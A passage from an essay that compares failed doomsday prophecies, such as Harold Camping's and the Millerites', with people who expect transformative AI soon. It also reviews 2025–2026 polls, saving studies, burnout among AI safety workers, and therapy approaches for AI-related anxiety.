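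Others spent their savings on warning people. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker in New York, spent $140,000 on advertisements, according to International Business Times' *What Is Harold Camping's Message To His Devastated Followers?*. GOOD's *I Don't Understand How Rapture Believers Are Taking It* gives the figure as almost $150,000. LAist relays a New York Times report about a mother who stopped working and saving for her three teenagers' college education. One of the teenagers had lost the motivation to work out what to do in life because their parents no longer cared.

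The best account of what happened next is Religion Dispatches' *A Year After the Non-Apocalypse*. Its reporter got to know roughly a dozen believers before the predicted date and kept in touch with those who would still talk. An engineer had spent well over half a million dollars, most of his retirement savings, on newspaper advertisements and a painted motorhome. A young musician had given up music, quit his job and put his life on hold for four years, which cost him friends and divided his family. Afterwards he no longer knew what he believed. A father of three apologised to the friends he had tried to convert, started believing again as October approached, and then decided he had been in a cult.

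The reporter's impression was that people who had risked little tended to go back to normal life, while those who had risked almost everything looked for a new interpretation. Sacrifice may make it harder to change one's mind, as Mowshowitz warns, or the people who sacrificed the most may have been those who were already the most convinced. A dozen interviews can't distinguish between these explanations or show how common such losses were, and nobody seems to have measured the followers' mental health before and after the date.

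Few donors could have expected their money back. Camping said he was not responsible for what followers had done (KASU, *Doomsday Redux*, 2011). A Family Radio board member hoped to repay people but couldn't promise it (KUNC, *Doomsday Believers Cope With An Intact World*, 2011). The network's net assets fell from $135 million to $29.2 million in the four years to the end of 2011 (Christianity Today, *Is Harold Camping's Radio Empire Nearing Its Own Apocalypse?*, 2013). Camping admitted in March 2012 that he had been wrong about the timing.

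### The Millerites

The most famous American case is the Millerites, followers of the farmer and self-taught Bible scholar William Miller. After earlier dates had passed, many settled on 22 October 1844, which came from Samuel Snow, a preacher in the movement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judgment Day?*. They waited in barns, on rooftops and beside the graves of relatives. One follower recalled weeping all night when nothing happened.

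Estimates of their number run from 50,000 to a million. Historians have found little reliable evidence for the popular story that they put on white robes to rise to heaven. They do not seem to have been mad. Augenblick and colleagues cite the historian Richard Kyle, who describes them as sober people, although contemporaries reported that they were willing to make very costly financial decisions as the dates approached.

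It is also misleading to say that the Millerites simply kept believing. Some decided that the important event of 22 October had taken place in heaven, gave up setting dates and became the Seventh-day Adventists, the church that supplied the comparison group in the Camping experiment. Another faction adopted new dates (1874, 1878 and 1881) and went on to form the Jehovah's Witnesses. These groups are easy to study because they grew into churches with millions of members. A farmer who sold his land, was disappointed and never spoke of it again left historians much less evidence.

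### When Prophecy Fails

The common belief that a failed prophecy makes believers more fervent comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said aliens had told her that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. No saucer came, and before dawn Martin received a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then phoned the newspapers, and their faith survived.

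Festinger explained this with his theory of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was false, and winning converts makes it feel truer. Charles Laughead, a doctor whose university had dismissed him for promoting Martin's teachings, said that night that he had burned every bridge and "can't afford to doubt".

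Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked this account against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that the group had been recruiting for months. Laughead's warnings had appeared in a magazine in September and October, and the group was planning a book. The psychologists also judged similar events differently. Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery salesman in early December, which they treated as part of a period of little recruiting. But they called it proselytising when she lectured an airman for an hour and a half on 18 December, after a saucer had failed to appear.

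The researchers had also influenced the group they were observing. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the crucial night he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead made his speech about doubt. Riecken then went back in and announced that his faith was restored. Martin then brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages from aliens.

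The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly also cites four studies of other religious groups, in which failed predictions generally reduced conviction or recruiting.

Kelly's case against the book's main claim is convincing, but parts of it go too far. A commenter in the forum discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that the psychologists' interference with the group doesn't prove they knew their conclusions were false. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general, and that flaws in one study don't undermine cognitive dissonance as a theory. Martin's remark to the magazine, which Kelly treats as recanting, also looks rather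 like the rationalising Festinger described.

When a prophecy fails, believers may reinterpret it, sometimes for months, but their belief doesn't generally grow stronger. Augenblick and colleagues read 1,538 posts on a message board used by Camping's followers and found that within hours members were proposing midnight in Jerusalem as the deadline, then adding an hour for daylight saving time. The movement had scattered by the end of October, according to *May 21st Movement* (Sarno, 2021).

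### Why they lost so much

The Martinezes could plan to run out of money on 21 May only because they had a date. People who expect the end at some unknown time have to keep some money in reserve. Near certainty also removed any reason for a fallback, and Camping said there was no "Plan B".

The worst losses came from irreversible acts. The engineer could not get his half a million dollars back, whereas Haubert could start thinking about his pension again on 22 May if all he had done was stop thinking about it.

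Camping's followers also had reasons to see sacrifice as a sign of faith. Brown believed the blood of the unsaved would be on his hands if he didn't warn them, and he saw the rift with his wife as a test foretold in the Bible. After May, believers said God was using the world's mockery to separate the wheat from the chaff. In such a group, someone who keeps a savings account can look half-hearted. But social pressure probably doesn't explain everything. Augenblick and colleagues found remarkably little social cohesion among the followers, who turned down $500 even when nobody in the group could see.

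Most people with short AI timelines have no single date in mind, and few are close to 98.6% sure of one. Some are nearly certain of the outcome, as Yudkowsky was in 2023, but not of its timing. They differ more in whether they could recover from being wrong. Soares has stopped adding to his pension but still has the account, whereas Aella is spending her savings.

Pressure to make sacrifices is harder to rule out. In an office where everyone pays the minimum into a pension, like the one Tobes heard about, a newcomer who pays in more may feel she has to explain herself. Their matching choices don't show that anyone there admired sacrifice, since people with similar beliefs may make similar choices independently. If the accountant joins a campaign, she could ask whether her colleagues there would think less of her for taking a fortnight's holiday. If they would, she should talk to someone outside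 the group before making any large sacrifice.

### A forecast with no date

People who expect transformative AI soon can fairly reply that a spread of probabilities is a different kind of belief from a prophecy. One of Camping's followers made the same distinction when he told Religion Dispatches that 21 May wasn't a prediction. Predictions can fail, he said, and with a 60% forecast "it may or may not rain".

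In the two-period saving example, someone who gives the world a 1.4% chance of continuing should save about 1.4% of their income, compared with 41% for the accountant. Her forecast gives her no reason to do what the Martinezes did.

But a forecast without a date can do a different kind of harm, because there is no day on which it clearly fails. Camping's followers knew by 22 October that his prediction was wrong. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, that won't refute the accountant's even odds, and she may by then have another forecast that gives even odds by 2034. Salamon's five-year sprint had already lasted thirteen years when she wrote about it. Someone who keeps renewing an emergency could lose more than the four years the musician lost.

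People can revise a forecast in good faith. AI forecasters have moved their dates later and earlier as evidence came in, whereas members of the message board moved their deadline only after each one had passed, and always by as little as possible. Even so, a person can use an honest revision as an excuse to keep waiting a little longer.

The accountant can avoid some of this by choosing a review date now, such as the end of 2028, and deciding what would make her go back to normal hours or normal saving. She should also write down her current odds. Before 21 May, the follower who talked about the weather had told the reporter the date was 100% certain. Afterwards he insisted he had never claimed to be sure, and he seemed genuinely surprised when the reporter read him his words.

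## Surveys and clinical work on worry about AI

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI worries them. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from the same month, in which 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (American Psychiatric Association, 2026), 53% of respondents were anxious about emerging technology, including AI, up from 44% a year earlier.

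The question's wording makes a big difference. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could potentially threaten survival, and someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be concerned about that. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race.

Concern also hasn't risen steadily as AI has improved. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. Politics seems to matter too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, although both groups had seen the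 same progress in AI.

### What a poll answer measures

Most polls can't distinguish someone who thinks AI might kill everyone but sleeps well and pays into a pension from someone who is too frightened to sleep but hasn't changed any of their plans.

The psychiatrists' poll comes closest to measuring distress, because the question was about anxiety. But the 53% includes people who were only "somewhat" anxious, and more people (62%) were anxious about paying their bills. The share of Americans who said they were more anxious in general than the year before also rose, from 43% to 48%, so AI may not explain the whole increase in anxiety about technology.

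*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is unfair, because a voter who can't pay the rent may care about extinction and still put the rent first. Others may think no politician will help. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. Still, the result shows that we can infer little about people's priorities from their saying they are worried.

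People also worry much less about their own jobs than about everyone else's. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports an earlier Quinnipiac poll in which 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general, but only 30% feared for their own jobs. Both answers can be right, since an economy can lose many jobs while most workers keep theirs. But a poll about jobs in general will make personal fear seem far more common than it is.

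### Fear for one's job and saving

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026, *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*). Economic theory predicts that people who fear for their jobs will instead save more while they still have an income, which economists call the *precautionary motive*.

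The researchers added questions to a nationally representative online survey of about 1,300 American household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025, and analysed the answers of those with jobs. Between the two surveys, the share of all workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings rose 10 points, from 11% to 21%, so a difference of 8 points is large.

The 8-point figure comes from comparing workers who are similar in other ways. Chapleau and colleagues adjusted for demographic, financial, geographic and job-related characteristics, the survey year, and whether a worker's saving rate had already fallen the year before. They included the earlier fall because someone who has had a run of bad luck or is gloomy about their finances might both fear AI and expect to save less.

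Tight budgets partly explain the link between fear of AI and expecting to save less. In 2025, about 41% of workers said they couldn't afford the same goods and services as the year before. Of these, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of those whose purchasing power had held up. Accounting for this made the link slightly weaker and less certain. Among workers who weren't worried about AI, those with squeezed budgets were 13 percentage points more likely to expect to save less. For workers with both squeezed budgets and worries about AI, the difference was nearly twice as large. Many of these workers may have had no spare money to save.

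The survey question is also hard to interpret. Workers said whether they expected to save a lower share of their earnings next year than this year. Someone who reacted to AI by saving as much as possible this year might say yes because they couldn't keep it up, and someone who expected to be out of work by the summer might say yes too. Chapleau and colleagues also define saving as money that people neither spend nor invest, so a worker who planned to move money from a bank account into shares might count as saving less. Some of those who expected to save less may have been acting prudently.

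The study's main limitation is that it measures fear of losing a job, which is different from expecting transformative AI. A call-centre worker may expect a chatbot to replace her by spring but assume that little else will change. Nate Soares expects a catastrophe but has given no sign of worrying about his job. The result therefore can't show whether people with short timelines spend down their savings. It does suggest that many of the people who would most need savings if AI caused mass unemployment are poorly placed to save. If the accountant has money to spare, she would do better to save some while she still has a salary.

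### Schooling, burnout and timelines

Some students are already changing their plans because of AI. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 42% of American bachelor's students, and 56% of those on shorter associate degrees, had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. Digital Watch's *Gallup finds AI is shaping some college students’ academic choices* adds that 16% of the 3,801 students said they had changed it. Changing majors is a bigger step than telling a pollster about a worry, but a student who switches from accounting to nursing because of AI still expects to have a career worth training for. That is ordinary career planning, which a student who thought the world would end by 2030 would have little reason to do.

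People who work on AI safety are more likely than most people to have thought about short timelines. The forum post *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* cites a survey of this group in which 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, 54% anxiety or worry, and 22% fear of death. Just over half said such problems had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most could still function, but they struggled to rest, stay motivated and keep work within limits.

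Commenters on the post suggested that career pressures, rather than the prospect of doom, might explain the distress. One used a chatbot to find figures for young academics, who are also ambitious and have long hours and uncertain careers, and many of the figures were similar. For example, 51% of the academics in one study had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Another commenter replied that AI safety is better funded than academia, so similar rates of distress suggest that the subject itself is harmful to mental health. A further reply pointed out that much of the work is insecure. Someone who has to reapply for their job every few months has good reason to be anxious even if AI turns out to be harmless. The people who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many of them lasting only a few months, while an estimate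 for 2025 found only about 1,100 full-time staff at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety.

These comparisons are rough, because "burnout" on a checklist isn't the same as a high score on a clinical questionnaire. The survey also can't show whether people with shorter timelines were worse off than colleagues doing the same work. Burnout is also rising in other technology jobs. Lenny's Newsletter (2026) found that burnout rose 11 points in a year among the tech workers it surveyed. About half of them felt that AI had made them more capable, and the other half felt shaken by it.

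No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure well how a person's AI timeline affects their mood, education, family plans or risk of burnout. Researchers do collect timelines, but these alone don't show how people feel or live. For example, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) surveyed members of the Swedish public about which developments they expected and when, and about a third expected an uncontrollable superintelligent AI to emerge.

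A useful study would record how likely each person thinks transformative AI is by each of several years, along with their mood, savings and plans for children, and then follow them as the Finnish researchers followed teenagers who feared nuclear war. It would also have to distinguish extinction from unemployment and abundance. Anyone who had already questioned people in the summer of 2026 could have used the sudden shortening of some forecasts that November to check whether those who revised their timelines also changed how they felt and what they did.

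### Five kinds of AI anxiety

*AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reports that more people are bringing their fears about AI to therapy. A therapist first has to find out what a patient is afraid of. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review of the research from a psychiatrist's point of view, distinguishes five kinds of fear. The table gives examples of how each might affect the accountant.

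| Kind of anxiety | What the person fears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and adaptation | Failing to learn or keep up | Her younger colleagues use tools she doesn't understand |
| Job and role loss | Losing work, and the identity and status that go with it | She can't imagine who she would be if she weren't an accountant |
| Distrust and loss of control | Surveillance, bias and unexplained decisions | A bank's system rejects her mortgage and nobody can say why |
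| Identity and the human–machine boundary | AI that seems conscious or human | A chatbot seems to understand her better than her partner does |
| Existential and catastrophic | The end of humanity or of a safe society | She doubts that a child born now would grow up |

One kind of worry about AI can lead to another. An accountant who can't keep up with new tools may start to fear for her job. Different worries call for different help, though. A training course could ease her fear of falling behind, but it would do nothing about a fear of human extinction.

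Jo thinks it would be premature to make AI anxiety a psychiatric diagnosis, because AI anxiety overlaps with older ideas such as job insecurity and *technostress*, the strain of using technology, and nobody has shown that it causes mental illness. Jo treats it as a source of stress that can trigger or worsen anxiety, depression or obsessive-compulsive symptoms in people who are already vulnerable. The evidence for even this link is thin. Lițan (2025), in *Mental health in the "era" of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 217 Romanian volunteers once and found that those with more technostress from AI tended to be more anxious and depressed. Technostress accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety and just under 10% in depression. The survey can't show that technostress was the cause, since anxious people may find technology more stressful. Answers to the questions about constant changes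 in technology were unrelated to either anxiety or depression.

*AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* describes a common questionnaire, the 21-item Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale. Its four parts cover learning about AI, losing jobs to it, its wider social risks (such as dependence on it) and humanlike machines. None is specifically about extinction or how soon AI will transform the world, so someone who is good with AI tools and likes robots could get a fairly low score while losing sleep over human extinction. Jo cites a study in which retired people, who have no jobs to lose, were especially anxious about AI, and suggests that unfamiliar technology is a major reason.

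*Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* combines five studies and finds a moderate level of anxiety, but it provides very little information about people who expect transformative AI soon.

### When to get help

Jo recommends that clinicians ask how AI has affected a patient's daily life and what worries them most about the future, and use standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Clinicians then have to judge whether the fear reflects a realistic risk or has become persistent and out of proportion to the threat. They should also check whether the patient can still test beliefs against reality. Worrying that AI may replace you is reasonable, but an unshakable belief that an AI is secretly controlling your thoughts needs a psychiatric assessment.

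It is hard to judge whether a fear is proportionate when experts disagree about the threat. A therapist who has never read an AI forecast may see the accountant's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 as a symptom, while some AI researchers would put the chance higher. Her ability to function is a better guide, and a therapist can assess it without having a view on AI. A fear can be both realistic and disabling, as it is for many cancer survivors.

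The signs that Jo tells clinicians to look for are also good reasons for someone to seek professional help:

- work or studies are suffering
- sleep is poor
- they are withdrawing from other people or avoiding anything to do with AI
- they can't stop searching for news about AI
- a chatbot is replacing friends, family or treatment

Someone with suicidal thoughts needs immediate help from a crisis line or emergency services, and shouldn't wait to find out whether their forecast about AI is reasonable.

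Some people in AI safety may be going without available help. The forum post calls for a network of therapists who understand the field. A coach replied that one directory already lists 80 providers. The coach also reported receiving only about a dozen enquiries from the wider effective altruism community outside its conferences, but doesn't market the service hard, so the number is weak evidence of how many people look for help. Some may not look because they fear a therapist will think they are deluded, or because they feel too busy.

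### Treating a fear that may be right

Therapists often help anxious people by showing them that they overestimate a danger. That works less well if the danger may be as large as the patient thinks.

In cognitive behavioural therapy, patients learn to notice automatic thoughts, examine the evidence and consider other interpretations. Jo gives the example of a patient who thinks AI will completely replace their job, and suggests the alternative that AI may automate some tasks but the patient's judgement, relationships and ethical responsibility will remain crucial. At the end of 2026, a therapist can't honestly promise an accountant that. Lifland and colleagues think AI could do her whole job before 2028, and if the therapist's reassurance proved wrong, she would have less reason to trust the rest of the treatment.

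The therapist can still question what the accountant adds to the forecast. "I'll lose my job, we'll lose our home and I won't cope" contains three predictions. Her savings, her partner's income and how she has handled earlier setbacks are evidence about the last two. If she believes disaster is as likely as not but lives as if it were certain, the therapist can point that out without disputing the odds.

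The behavioural part of the therapy includes gradually doing things the patient has been avoiding. Jo suggests starting to use AI for simple tasks such as summarising a document. This could show someone who fears new technology that they can manage it, but not that AI won't cause extinction. An accountant who watches AI finish her week's work in ten minutes might become more worried about her job. She might benefit more from not reading forecasts for a week and seeing whether anything bad happens as a result.

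Acceptance and commitment therapy, which Weems and colleagues also recommend, suits a possibly realistic fear better because it doesn't require the thought to be false. The patient practises changing "I will fail because of AI" into "I am having the thought that I will fail because of AI", which makes it easier to notice the thought without obeying it. She then asks what she wants to do today even if she stays anxious. The accountant might decide to have dinner with her partner and fill in the pension form. A therapist may wrongly treat a practical problem as only a thought. If the accountant is running up debts because she expects the world to end, she also needs a budget.

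*Meaning-centred psychotherapy* addresses the belief that people without jobs are worthless by helping them find value in their relationships, responsibilities and life story. Therapists have used it with cancer patients, so it doesn't depend on promising that all will be well. But one of Jo's suggested questions, "What is my role that AI cannot replace?", is a poor one, because the next AI system could make the answer false. A mother's importance to her child doesn't depend on her being better at the job than a machine. Jo's other question, about what attitude to take to an uncertain future, will stay useful for longer. Fear of extinction is harder to treat with this therapy than fear of unemployment. Someone dying of cancer can take comfort in the people and work that will outlast them, but extinction would remove that comfort, and Scheffler argues that much of what we do would then seem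 less worthwhile.

Jo also recommends teaching patients how AI works, so that they come to see it as a tool they can understand and manage. Studies find that people who know more about AI tend to be less anxious about it. But many experts dispute whether people can control advanced AI, so a therapist shouldn't present such control as a fact. The high rate of anxiety among AI safety workers is also a reason to doubt that knowledge always calms people. Jo's advice about daily habits is easier to follow whatever one believes about AI. It includes choosing a few reliable sources, limiting the time spent on them, not searching for AI news before bed, and seeing people in person.

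Hardly anyone has tested these treatments on AI anxiety. Jo writes that "interventional studies on AIA [AI anxiety] are limited" and calls for research on whether any of the approaches work. The arguments for the treatments rest mainly on studies of other kinds of distress. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs group programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy, plans to make AI safety workers a priority. Its operations lead says the programme may add four to eight productive hours to a person's week, but this is the provider's own estimate, based on earlier groups with more general membership.

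In the nearest randomised trial, Gökmen and Demir Gökmen's *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, patients who received a short, structured explanation of AI before an operation were less anxious and felt more in control than patients who received the same amount of supportive conversation. The trial had a single centre, the participants weren't blind to which conversation they were getting, and the researchers think they probably overestimated the benefit. They also measured it only before the operation, whereas the accountant may have to live with her fear for years. The therapy that eased cancer survivors' fear of recurrence is a better guide for her, because those patients also had good reason to be afraid.
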